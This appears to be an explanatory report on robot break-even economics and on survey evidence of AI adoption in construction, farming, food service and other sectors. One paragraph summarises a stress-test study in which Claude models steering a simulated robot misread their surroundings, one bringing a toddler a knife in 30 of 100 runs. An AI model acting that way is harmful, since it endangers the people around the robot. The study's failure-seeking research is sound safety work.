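The number of hours a robot must work to break even depends heavily on the wage it replaces. An $80,000-a-year robot would have to work about 4,700 hours a year to match a farm worker's median pay of $17 an hour, and about 5,300 hours to match the $15 of someone who serves food. Counting payroll taxes and insurance would lower these figures somewhat. A ten-week harvest has only 1,680 hours, even if the robot picks day and night. A restaurant that opens 16 hours a day, every day, offers 5,840 hours, but it isn't busy for most of them. At the construction average of nearly $38 an hour, the robot would need about 2,100 hours, roughly one full-time job. On price alone, construction has the most to gain from a robot, but its workplaces are the least suitable for one.

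### A painting contractor's sums

In an invented example, painters cost a contractor $30 an hour, including taxes and insurance, and each works 2,000 hours a year. A robot that sprays walls costs $120,000 and lasts five years. Installation and training cost another $15,000, and upkeep, software and power come to $8,000 a year. Moving the robot from room to room and checking its work takes one paid hour for every four the robot runs.

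| Per year | Robot does a painter's whole job | Robot does the walls only |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work taken over | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Wages saved | $60,000 | $36,000 |
| Machine | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Installation and training | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Upkeep, software and power | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Supervision | $15,000 | $9,000 |
| Gain or loss | +$10,000 | -$8,000 |

The robot costs $35,000 a year, including installation and upkeep, no matter how many hours it runs. Each hour of use saves $30 in wages but requires $7.50 of supervision, for a net saving of $22.50. The contractor breaks even at about 1,560 hours a year (35,000 ÷ 22.50).

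The table generously assumes that the robot paints as fast as a person. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a review by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI. They do not regard speed as the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. That is a fair argument in a warehouse where the robot seldom needs help, but not where a person has to stand by. If the spraying robot worked at half a painter's speed, each hour would save $15 in wages but still require $7.50 of supervision, and the break-even point would rise to about 4,700 hours. At a quarter of a painter's speed, supervision would cost as much as the robot saved in wages, so the robot would never pay for itself.

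### The tasks left over

In the second column of the table, the painter spends 60 percent of the year on walls. The robot does none of the remaining work, which is masking windows, moving ladders and furniture, and touching up corners. The contractor's loss stays at $8,000 only if the contractor finds other paid work for the hours the robot frees. In a one-painter firm, the painter still has to be on site to do the masking. If the painter is paid for the whole day, the wage bill doesn't fall, and the contractor is $35,000 a year worse off.

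A larger firm can do better. A crew of four painters works 8,000 hours a year. If the robot takes over 2,000 hours of wall painting and needs 500 hours of supervision, 6,500 hours remain, which three painters can cover with some overtime. The contractor gets the full $10,000 gain because the crew can share the leftover tasks. Most farms and many small building firms don't have a crew that could do this.

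The contractor could instead buy machines for the leftover tasks. Suppose masking takes 400 hours a year, moving things and touching up take 200 hours each, and a machine for each task costs $20,000 a year. The masking machine would then cost $50 per hour of work and the other two $100, compared with $30 for a person. All four machines would cost $95,000 a year, before supervision, to replace a painter who costs $60,000. The first task to be automated is usually one that fills much of the day, so each machine added after it is used for fewer hours.

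Anthropic's researchers found the same problem with welders. A robot with cameras and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the finished joint. Automating those tasks too would cost about five times as much as employing a person, 최 reports. By contrast, robots can do 97 percent of hand packing, one of the occupations where they already compete on cost.

Farm, construction and kitchen jobs are more like the welder's than the packer's. A line cook grills, but also restocks the fridge, wipes down the counter and signs for deliveries. A farmhand may drive a tractor in the morning and mend a fence after lunch.

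### Forty years at past prices

Robot prices have fallen by about 3 percent a year. Anthropic estimates that if this continues, robots will be cheaper than people for 10 percent of job tasks in about 40 years.

If robot prices kept falling at the usual 3 percent a year, they would reach about 30 percent of today's level after forty years. The first 20 percent cut, which would take about seven years, raises the share of working time in which robots are cost-competitive only from 0.3 to 0.8 percent. Most of the increase comes later, as prices drop far enough for robots to compete in large occupations that pay ordinary wages.

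The date is therefore very sensitive to the rate. If prices fell by 10 percent a year, they would reach the same level in about 12 years. Cheaper robots would still face other barriers, and Anthropic names capabilities, customers' preferences and regulation. Nor would a robot's price alone extend what it can do. By Anthropic's reckoning, robots have learned each year to do about 2 percent of the physical work that was previously beyond them. At that pace, the quarter of physical work they can't do now would shrink to about an eighth in 40 years. (Over the past 50 years, the jobs most exposed to robots also had larger falls in pay and employment than other jobs.)

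### What general-purpose robots can do now

Most robots in use today do one job in a place set up for them. The case for faster change depends on robots that can do many jobs in places nobody has prepared, and on the AI that would run them.

Rivière and Denain reviewed, task by task, what autonomous robots could do in February 2026. Robots could already navigate well enough for commercial use, delivering food in several cities and moving goods through warehouses. They could also handle objects in controlled places. Amazon's Vulcan arm, which works in an area that people stay out of, picks and stows items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. Roboticists told the reviewers that warehouse systems of this kind succeed more than 99 percent of the time. A humanoid from the company Figure sorted parcels on a conveyor belt for an hour with 95 percent accuracy, at about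 a quarter of a worker's speed.

Two of the hardest tasks on Rivière and Denain's list resemble the work of builders and cooks. No robot could assemble flat-pack furniture. In the nearest attempt, at the University of California, Berkeley, the robot held planks in position while a person drove all the screws. Robots had grilled meat and made a sandwich, but none had attempted a complete recipe for pasta or salad. Rivière and Denain say the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without retraining. Robots can work without it in a warehouse, where the owner can keep the surroundings stable, but not on a building site.

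Robots have improved since February. In September 2026, Figure's Helix 2.5 system succeeded at 56 percent of tasks in 30 homes it had not been in before (Hart, 2026, *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*). It succeeded 67 percent of the time at making beds and 40 percent of the time at tidying toys. Working at all in an unfamiliar home is a considerable advance on a demonstration in the developer's own laboratory. But at a 56 percent success rate, an employer would still need a person to check every task and redo almost half of them.

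Humanoid robots are also still rare. Hart cites an International Federation of Robotics count of about 7,000 in industrial and professional use in 2025.

Some robots that appear autonomous are steered by people. In MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026), a reporter hired a humanoid cleaner and found that operators a few miles away were steering it by video. The company, Tau, is open about this and keeps the price low because it wants recordings of the work. Chatbots learned from the internet, but there is no comparable archive of physical skills such as how hard to press on a mop. A remotely steered robot saves very little labour, since somebody is working whenever it moves. It could still be useful if one operator could look after several robots or work from somewhere with lower wages.

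### The case for faster change

The strongest reason to doubt the 40-year figure is that it is based on the price of the machine. General AI could change the contractor's other costs much faster. Sartor and colleagues note that hardware prices, installation costs and the skill needed to program a robot have all long held back adoption.

Robot developers now start with a foundation model, which learns general skills from large amounts of text, video, simulation or robot recordings, and then adjust it to a particular task. Rivière and Denain describe a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, across 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, in which a model built this way matched or beat models trained from scratch for a single task on nearly every task. A robot that needs less training for each new job would be cheaper to move between jobs, which is what a small contractor needs.

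AI models that were not designed for robots can now operate them. In an August 2025 experiment, teams of Anthropic staff with no robotics training programmed a robot dog. The company's best model at the time could not do the tasks by itself and got stuck on connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the quickest human team on every task the teams had completed. The paper also says that language models are still far from having solved robotics. The result is mainly relevant to the cost of setting up a robot, because much of the difficulty was in the software.

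By the end of the year, general models were also better at moving objects. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which OpenAI's Astra beat the best specialised robot models at manipulation. In the paper's own experiments, five Claude models controlled a simulated robot in everyday situations and often misread their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, although the models nearly always behaved safely when the researchers described the same situations in text. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the rates don't predict how often accidents would happen. But a restaurant or building firm would want someone to watch a robot that made such mistakes, and that person's wages would add to the cost of using it.

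For the painting contractor, software that widens the robot's range of tasks could improve its economics more than decades of gradual price cuts. The robot that does only walls loses the contractor $8,000 a year. If AI made installation free, the loss would be $5,000. If the robot needed no supervision, the contractor would gain $1,000. If it could also do the masking, moving and touching up at a painter's speed, it would take over the whole job and the gain would be $10,000, or $25,000 without supervision. For the walls-only robot to break even through a lower price alone, its price would have to fall by a third, which would take about 13 years at 3 percent a year.

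Prices may also fall faster than before if manufacturers build humanoids in large numbers. Elon Musk told investors in October 2026 that Tesla had begun early production on a line designed to make a million of its Optimus humanoids a year, according to Palihapitiya (2026), in *Physical AI*. At full output, the line would take less than three days to build as many full-size humanoids as the world bought in 2025. Design capacity does not guarantee sales, however, and even some investors in robots doubt that humanoids suit most industrial work. Travis Kalanick, whose company Atoms received a $1.7 billion investment in the summer of 2026, sees humanoids as fit for "low-scale tasks in human environments" and favours specialised machines for industry. Much of the work in small kitchens and on small building jobs is low-scale, so his view implies that humanoids matter more there than in factories.

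Forecasts of general-purpose robots have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected predictions going back decades, including a Wall Street analyst's remark in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away and a South Korean minister's forecast in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. Those forecasts predate foundation models, and the progress of the past year is real, so past failures are a reason to doubt when such robots will arrive more than whether they will. Forty years looks too long for warehouses and packing lines, where robots already work and price is the only obstacle. For roofing, fruit picking or a small restaurant kitchen, the date depends on whether one affordable machine can learn to do most of a worker's daily tasks unsupervised, which no robot had done by the end of 2026.

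## What employers in each sector report

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), sent to firms every two weeks, is the largest regular count of US employers that use AI. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the results by the consultant Kent Applied, puts the share of employers using AI at 25 percent for the two weeks to November 1, 2026. Construction, transport and food service are below the average, and the Bureau leaves farms out of the survey.

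### How the survey works

Each year the U.S. Census Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses that have employees, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). It splits them into six panels of about 200,000 and contacts one panel every two weeks, so each firm gets the questionnaire once every twelve weeks. Respondents report whether their business used AI in the last two weeks by answering yes, no or don't know, so a builder who tried a chatbot in March and gave it up counts as a "no" in June.

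About one respondent in ten answers "don't know", and the Bureau keeps these firms in the total, which slightly lowers the published rate. In the survey covering late September 2026, 27.6 percent of health care firms answered yes and 63.0 percent answered no. Excluding the "don't know" answers, the rate would have been about 30 percent.

Answering the Census Bureau's survey is voluntary, and most firms don't. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues 2026, Census working paper CES-26-25) uses about 117,000 replies from the winter of 2025–26, a response rate of around 10 percent, down from about 16 percent two years earlier. The Bureau weights the replies by state, sector and size, so a shortage of answers from small builders does not distort the total. But if builders who use AI are more likely to answer than those who don't, construction's reported rate of AI use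 will be too high, and weighting by size cannot correct that.

Estimates for single sectors are also imprecise. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, puts their standard errors at about 1 to 3 percentage points, so a two-point gap between construction and transport in one survey could easily be due to chance.

### Two changes to the question

Until autumn 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A contractor who used a chatbot only to write bids could truthfully answer no. On November 17, 2025, the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, which includes bids, bookkeeping, advertising and email.

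The AI adoption rate was 10 percent in September 2025 under the old wording and 17.3 percent in November under the new one. Very little of that increase was real growth. The old rate had risen by only 3.9 points in the year to September, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note. With the new wording, the rate rose by 10.6 points, or 47 percent, in professional services, which include law, accounting and engineering firms. In manufacturing it rose by 7.5 points, or 159 percent, from about 5 percent to about 12. Factories evidently used AI more in the office than on the production line, and the same is probably true of building firms.

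Older figures belong to a separate series because the survey question was worded differently, and comparing them with 2026 rates would make the change in wording look like rapid growth. Under the old wording in 2024, the BTOS rate of AI use was 4.4 percent for all firms, 1.5 percent for construction and 1.3 percent for accommodation and food services. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), which covered a slightly different period, reported 1.4 percent for both construction and agriculture, and 18.1 percent for information, the sector that includes software, publishing and telecoms.

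The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note in brackets that this used to be called AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) traced the change to a presidential order. The new question also replaces technical terms like machine learning with examples such as forecasting, pricing and customer service. The national rate barely moved, from 24.6 percent in the last survey with the old term to 24.2 and then 25.0 percent. The rate in health care fell from 27.6 to 24.6 percent. The new wording could have caused that, but a three-point fall in one sector could also be noise.

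### What "agriculture" means in BTOS

The Bureau excludes crop and livestock farms from its sample. Its sector for agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting covers only loggers, fishing and trapping businesses, and firms that serve farms, such as cotton gins, harvesting crews and farm labour contractors. The 1.4 percent for agriculture in 2024 therefore does not include farms. Even for the firms it does cover, Bonney and colleagues withheld the share of workers whose employers use AI, because they doubted the quality of the data.

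Adding farms to the sample would fill only part of the gap, because BTOS covers only employers and most farms hire nobody. It also leaves out self-employed roofers with no staff for the same reason. The Bureau excludes railroads, the Postal Service and public administration as well. Because it samples only private employers, the transport figure does not cover a city's bus drivers, and the utilities figure does not cover a town's own water department.

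### The sectors in order

No single survey gives a reliable rate for every sector, so the table below combines several. The figures for the end of 2025 are four-survey averages taken from Allen and Kent Applied's table, with the manufacturing figure calculated from the increase Allen reported. The later figures come from Kent Applied, the Bureau's article *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and Poets&Quants for Undergrads, an education news site that reported BTOS results from around the middle of the year.

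| Sector | End of 2025 | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 43.7% (mid-year) |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 33% | 37.6% (mid-year) |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 36.0% (mid-year) |
| Health care and social assistance | 20% | 25.3% (October) |
| All firms | 18% | 25.0% (October) |
| Retail | – | about 14% (April) |
| Wholesale | 13% | – |
| Manufacturing | 12% | – |
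| Accommodation and food services | 8% | – |

Construction and transport also belong in the lower half. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which charts the national results for winter 2025–26, names agriculture, transport and construction as the physical industries that lag behind in AI use. Utilities are harder to place because the sector has so few firms that the Bureau samples it as one nationwide group instead of state by state.

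If AI use in accommodation and food services has grown at the national pace since the end of 2025, the sector's rate is now about 11 percent. The rate for restaurants alone may be lower, because the sector includes hotels, whose reception and booking work suits a chatbot better than kitchen work does.

Health care, an essential sector, has an average rate of AI use, but the rate varies widely within the sector. Nursing and residential care homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services, according to Kent Applied. As in construction and food, firms whose staff spend more of the day on physical work are less likely to use AI.

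Even at the top of the table, most firms answered no or "don't know". The largest companies are the only group in which a clear majority uses AI. Poets&Quants for Undergrads reports that 77 percent of information firms with at least 250 employees use it.

### How small firms lower a sector's rate

The rates so far are firm-weighted, so every firm counts once regardless of size. An employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its staff, which gives the share of workers whose employer uses AI.

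In each of two invented sectors with 1,000 firms, 10 percent of the small firms and 40 percent of the large ones use AI. The only difference is that almost all the firms in one sector, construction, are small.

| | Builders | Food factories |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms (5 workers each) | 980 | 600 |
| Large firms (200 workers each) | 20 | 400 |
| Small firms using AI | 98 | 60 |
| Large firms using AI | 8 | 160 |
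| Firm-weighted rate | 10.6% | 22.0% |
| Workers in the sector | 8,900 | 83,000 |
| Workers at firms using AI | 2,090 | 32,300 |
| Employment-weighted rate | 23.5% | 38.9% |

Food factories use AI at twice the rate of builders, but a builder and a food factory of the same size are equally likely to use it. The rate for builders more than doubles when it counts workers instead of firms, because 20 large companies employ almost half of the sector's staff.

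Jobs are also concentrated in large firms across the whole economy. By Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9 percent of US firms and have 56 percent of the jobs. As a result, the 18 percent of firms that Bonney and colleagues found using AI in the winter of 2025–26 had 32 percent of the jobs.

Firm size does not explain most of construction's or food service's low position, however. Across six surveys up to early October 2026, Willison found that AI use averaged 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3 percent among those with one to four, the same as the average for all firms. A sector made up entirely of tiny firms would therefore match the national rate if its firms used AI as much as tiny firms in general. Many of America's tiniest firms are consultants, designers and estate agents, whose work is mostly writing and talking. The type of work a firm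 does matters more than its size, and the North Carolina analysts likewise found wider gaps between industries than between firm sizes. In the 2024 paper, weighting by employment raised construction's rate only from 1.4 to 1.9 percent.

Firms that don't plan to use AI most often say it doesn't apply to their business. The next most common reason is that they don't know what it can do, and fewer firms cite cost. Builders who say AI doesn't apply to them may be thinking of physical work such as roofing and not of paperwork.

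### What firms use AI for

In winter 2025–26, the Bureau added questions on how firms use AI, and the results show fairly shallow use. Of the firms using AI, 57 percent applied it in three or fewer business functions, most commonly sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. A restaurant that fits this pattern would use AI for adverts and menu descriptions but very little in the kitchen.

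The Bureau also asked whether employees had used AI in their work. They had at 23 percent of firms, compared with 18 percent where the business itself used it. Some of these workers probably use a chatbot that their firm never adopted. But the question about employees covered six months and the one about the business covered two weeks, and the longer period would produce a higher figure anyway. Where employees used generative AI, the most common task was writing or editing, at 85 percent of firms, followed by searching for information, at 50 percent.

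Firms in the survey expected the rate to rise from 18 percent to 22 percent within six months. In late July 2026 it was 21.8 percent, so their forecast was accurate.

### Job cuts

The Bureau asked firms that use AI how it had affected their employment, and 2 percent reported a reduction. That is about 0.4 percent of all US firms. In North Carolina, about 97 percent of firms that use AI reported no change in employment.

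AI replaced tasks more often than jobs. Nationally, about 10 percent of the firms using AI had replaced an employee's task with it, and 16 percent had replaced software or equipment. Of the firms that had replaced employees' tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number. Bonney and colleagues report that 66 percent of users rely on AI to help with tasks without replacing any. That share probably leaves out many users, since more than half of AI-using firms ticked "none of the above" when the Bureau asked whether AI had supplemented or replaced anything.

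The 2 percent figure is a limited measure of lost work because it counts firms, so a bank that cuts a thousand jobs weighs the same as a café that cuts one. A contractor who leaves an office post vacant because a chatbot now does the filing may also report no change in employment. The figure is low partly because most users do little with AI. Firms that applied it in more functions, or invested more in their operations to support it, were more likely to report cuts. Employees' use of AI for their own tasks was not significantly associated with cuts after accounting for those two factors. These are correlations, and a firm that was already shrinking may have turned to AI to save money, but they are still a reason to expect more cuts as firms use AI more extensively, at least in offices.

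*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three.

### Why other surveys give higher rates

Other American figures are two or three times as high as the Census Bureau's. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of 1,032 executives in November 2025 found that 78 percent of workers were at firms that use AI. Allen attributes most of the gap with BTOS to differences in the surveys' samples and weighting. But his note came out a month before the Bureau published its employment-weighted rate of 32 percent in CES-26-25. Weighting by employment closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap between the two surveys.

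The wording of the question probably explains much of the remaining gap between the Atlanta Fed and Census figures. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics, self-driving vehicles and image processing, and counts a firm as using AI if it uses any of them. The list reminds people of technologies they would not otherwise have called AI. A senior executive may also know about tools that the bookkeeper who fills in a Census form has never seen, or feel some pressure to look up to date.

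Payment records give another high number. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, states that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data come from customers of Ramp, a business spending company. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) points out that the figure of 55.9 percent describes Ramp's own sample of about 85,000 businesses. That sample is unlikely to include a two-person drywall firm that pays its suppliers by cheque. Payment data don't depend on anyone's memory or interpretation, but they miss firms whose staff use only free chatbots.

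### Europe and the United Kingdom

Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, surveys only firms with at least ten employees, so its rates exclude most builders and cafés of the kind that dominate the American count. Its industry list starts with manufacturing, so it also excludes farms. The US headline rate leaves out ordinary farms too.

The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* puts the share of EU businesses using AI at 20 percent in 2025, up from 7.7 percent in 2021, with Denmark at 42 percent and Romania at 5.2 percent. According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises*, the 2021 share was highest in information and communication, at 25 percent, and lowest in construction and accommodation, at 5 percent. Energy and water utilities were at 9 percent.

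*State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026*, published by the commercial site Inzonex, cites Eurostat for more recent adoption rates of 17.3 percent in manufacturing, 11.2 percent in transport and storage, and 10.8 percent in construction. Inzonex dates these to 2024 but cites a 2025 edition of Eurostat's article, so they may well be the 2025 rates. Construction's rate would be about four-fifths of the EU average if the year is 2024 and a little over half of it if the year is 2025. Either way, it has roughly doubled since 2021 and remains below average, as it does in the US.

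Adoption figures go out of date quickly. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that 37 percent of German firms with ten or more employees use AI, up from 26 percent a year earlier. In Finland, adoption rose 17 points to 55 percent, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Adoption in the Finnish publishing and ICT industry reached 96 percent, a level no American sector approaches in BTOS.

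Surveys that ask different questions report different levels of AI adoption but rank sectors similarly. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a euro-area study that put adoption in Finland above 80 percent, far higher than Statistics Finland's 55 percent. The study also found that construction, accommodation and transport lagged behind technology-heavy industries. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, found that smaller firms lagged behind larger ones in every country studied. Construction's place near the bottom in so many different surveys is better evidence than any single percentage for the sector.

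Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries, including the United Kingdom, and report that 69 percent of firms across the four use AI. Senior managers gave the answers, as they did for the Atlanta Fed's 78 percent, so the 69 percent should not be compared with BTOS or Eurostat figures.

### What a "yes" can hide

The employment-weighted rate counts every worker at a company that reports using AI, including those who don't use it themselves. Suppose two roofing companies have fifty workers each. At one, only the office manager uses AI, a chatbot that tidies up emails on Friday afternoons. At the other, all fifty workers use an AI tool each morning to plan the day and check measurements. Both companies report using AI, so the rate counts fifty workers at each.

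Of the two roofing companies, the first is probably more typical of these sectors, because sales, strategy and office tasks are the most common uses of AI. Even the heaviest use in many firms may be light. More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study regularly used AI themselves, but use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Better survey questions can distinguish between the two companies. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, covers whether a firm uses AI, what percentage of its staff use it and how often.

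A "no" answer can also be misleading. Bonney and colleagues warned in 2024 that firms may unknowingly rely on AI inside systems or services they buy, and that BTOS may miss this use. Office software companies usually advertise their AI, but the owner of a machine that uses AI may think of it as just a better machine. A harvesting crew whose combine adjusts itself by camera might answer no, while a labour contractor who writes job adverts with a chatbot answers yes. In farm services, construction and food service, the survey is therefore likely to detect office chatbots more reliably than AI in equipment.

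## What workers report and what chatbot records show

US workers report more AI use than their employers do. About a quarter of firms told the Census Bureau in autumn 2026 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks, while about half of employees say they use it at work at least occasionally. Chatbot companies also publish studies of their users' conversations, in which the work of cooks and builders rarely appears.

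### From a few times a year to every day

In August 2026, 16 percent of US employees used AI at work daily, 32 percent used it at least a few times a week and 53 percent at least a few times a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's page tracking AI use. The other 47 percent used it less than a few times a year or never. The share of workers who use AI is therefore about one in six or more than half, depending on how often someone must use it to count as a user.

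Daily AI use in August was 44 percent in technology, 29 percent in finance and 24 percent in professional services. For the other seven industries, Gallup's summary gives only a range, from 8 to 17 percent. An older breakdown lists the same three leading industries plus colleges, schools, social services, government, health care, manufacturing and retail (Kemp, in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*). It has no separate line for construction, farming or food service, and the August list is probably the same.

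The nearest substitute is Gallup's split between jobs that people could reasonably do remotely and jobs that they could not.

| Employees, late 2025 | At least a few times a year | At least a few times a week | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46% | 26% | 12% |
| Technology | 77% | 57% | 31% |
| Professional services | 62% | 36% | 16% |
| Retail | 33% | 19% | 10% |
| Jobs that people could do remotely | 66% | 40% | 19% |
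| Jobs that people could not do remotely | 32% | 17% | 7% |

In technology, two and a half times as many people use AI at least a few times a year as use it daily. In jobs tied to a place, the ratio is more than four and a half to one. The first column includes both a roofer who once asked a chatbot about a building code and a programmer who has an AI running all day. The bottom row also covers nurses and shop assistants, so it is only a rough guide to AI use on building sites and in kitchens.

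AI use has grown steadily. By February 2026, half of employees used AI at least a few times a year, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. Between late 2025 and August 2026, daily use rose by four percentage points across the workforce and by 13 in technology.

AI use varies by rank as well as by industry. In late 2025, 69 percent of leaders, 55 percent of managers and 40 percent of employees with no management role used AI at least a few times a year. Gallup attributes this partly to leaders being more likely to have desk jobs. Jones (2026) reports in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that AI users are also more likely to hold good-quality jobs already.

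Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that the most common uses of AI are writing and editing (51 percent of users), search or research (49 percent) and general problem-solving (39 percent). Frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how much they collaborate or how hard they have to think (Kemp 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). A line cook spends very little of a shift searching or writing, so there is less time for AI to save.

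### The three sectors in the Real-Time Population Survey

The Real-Time Population Survey covers farming, construction and food service. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use it to survey about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 online every quarter. Since August 2024 they have asked those with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The question does not specify a time period. In May 2026, 45.2 percent answered yes, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), a set of tables in the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

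Results for a single industry fluctuate from one survey to the next. In FRED's figures, construction rose from 42.8 percent in November 2025 to 51.4 percent in February 2026, then fell to 43.5 percent in May. Averaging four surveys at a time reduces these swings.

| Workers in | Average, Aug 2024 to May 2025 | Average, Aug 2025 to May 2026 | May 2026 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 33.0% | 41.7% | 45.2% |
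| Construction industry | 35.0% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Construction and extraction occupations | 33.5% | 33.4% | 33.9% |
| Agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting | 35.0% | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| Accommodation and food services | 17.6% | 24.4% | 30.5% |

Construction is about average in the worker survey, although it is among the lowest sectors in employer surveys. Much of the difference comes from the industry's office staff. Use in construction occupations, a category that excludes most office staff, has not grown in two years. If about three-fifths of the industry's workers are in a trade, the averages imply that around 60 percent of the rest use generative AI, close to the 63 percent that Allen gives for finance in the same survey in November 2025.

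About a third of tradespeople say they use generative AI, close to the 32 percent Gallup found in jobs that cannot be done remotely. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so their agreement makes a third a reasonable estimate of occasional use in manual work. Daily use is much lower, at 7 percent in Gallup's figures for the same kind of job.

AI use in accommodation and food services started far below that in farming and has nearly caught up. FRED has no separate figure for restaurants. The rate in farming has not risen since 2024, but the sample is too small to rule out growth. The last four surveys reached about 3,500 workers each. If 1 or 2 percent of them work in farming, forestry or fishing, each survey includes 35 to 70 such workers, and the margin of error is 11 to 16 percentage points. FRED's table puts the farming rate at 34.8 percent, but the true figure could be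 from about 20 to 50 percent.

The farming rate may also be too high. The survey excludes people over 64, and many American farmers are older than that. Respondents come from a paid online panel run by the survey company Qualtrics, and a crop picker who fills in online surveys probably uses chatbots more than one who doesn't. The researchers' results closely matched government surveys on hours, earnings and working from home, as well as an estimate of ChatGPT use from a survey that recruited people by home address. But these checks cover the whole workforce and would not reveal a bias among farm labourers.

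### Use by occupation and by task

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) pooled the last four surveys in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* to compare detailed occupations. They found that 87.3 percent of computer and information research scientists use generative AI for work, compared with 26.2 percent of food preparation and serving supervisors, 11.3 percent of fast food and counter workers and 10.4 percent of painters and paperhangers.

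The one exception to this pattern is construction equipment operators, who drive machines such as excavators and rollers. Among them, 60.7 percent said yes, three times the share predicted from Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. Bick and colleagues point out that workers in jobs with higher shares than predicted tend to have a lot of freedom in how they work. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, because they published figures for any occupation with 20 or more respondents, and a group of 20 has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

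The researchers also showed each worker the ten most important activities for the worker's occupation in O\*NET, and asked which ones the worker did and which of those generative AI regularly helped with. About 61 percent of people who read documents to gather technical information use AI for it. Nobody reported using it to present menus to customers or to drive vehicles to or at work sites. No task in the whole economy had a rate above 70 percent.

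*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the researchers' summary for the think tank Equitable Growth, calls adoption "widespread" but "shallow". At least a fifth of workers use generative AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, but more than half use it in only 40 percent. Workers spent 6.3 percent of all US work hours using it in May 2026 and saved an estimated 2.2 percent of work hours, according to figures from the same survey in Nordqvist's *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (2026). Spread across the 45 percent of workers who use it, that 6.3 percent comes to about one work hour in seven for the average user.

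Two workers with the same job often give opposite answers about whether they use AI. A worker's detailed occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation in who uses it. When Bick and colleagues tried to predict whether a person used AI for a given task, the task alone explained 11 percent of the variation, and the task and the person's identity together explained 44 percent. Age, education, sex and race explained little of the variation.

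Bick and colleagues think learning is part of the reason. Someone who has worked out how to use a chatbot for one task finds it easier to use for the next. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, out of an average of 4.7. They may have been keener on AI to begin with, so the researchers also looked at workers whose other tasks are ones that most people use AI for. These workers were more likely to use it for the remaining task too, even compared with others in the same broad type of occupation.

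If this is right, AI could spread through a restaurant without the owner buying anything. More than half of adults already use it outside work, and a waiter who plans holidays with a chatbot may try using it for the rota. But it would suit few of a waiter's tasks, because most of the job is carrying plates and talking to customers.

### Why more workers than firms report AI

In November 2025, 41 percent of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for their jobs. Around the same time, 18 percent of firms in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey used AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment.

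The Bureau's two-week limit explains some of the remaining difference. According to Allen, only 35 percent of workers had used generative AI in the past week.

The remaining figures, 32 and 35 percent, are close but not directly comparable, because the 32 percent also counts workers who never use their firm's AI. If half of the employees at these firms use it themselves, they would account for 16 of the 35 points. The other 19 would be people whose employers answered no or "don't know", or who work for themselves and fall outside the Bureau's survey.

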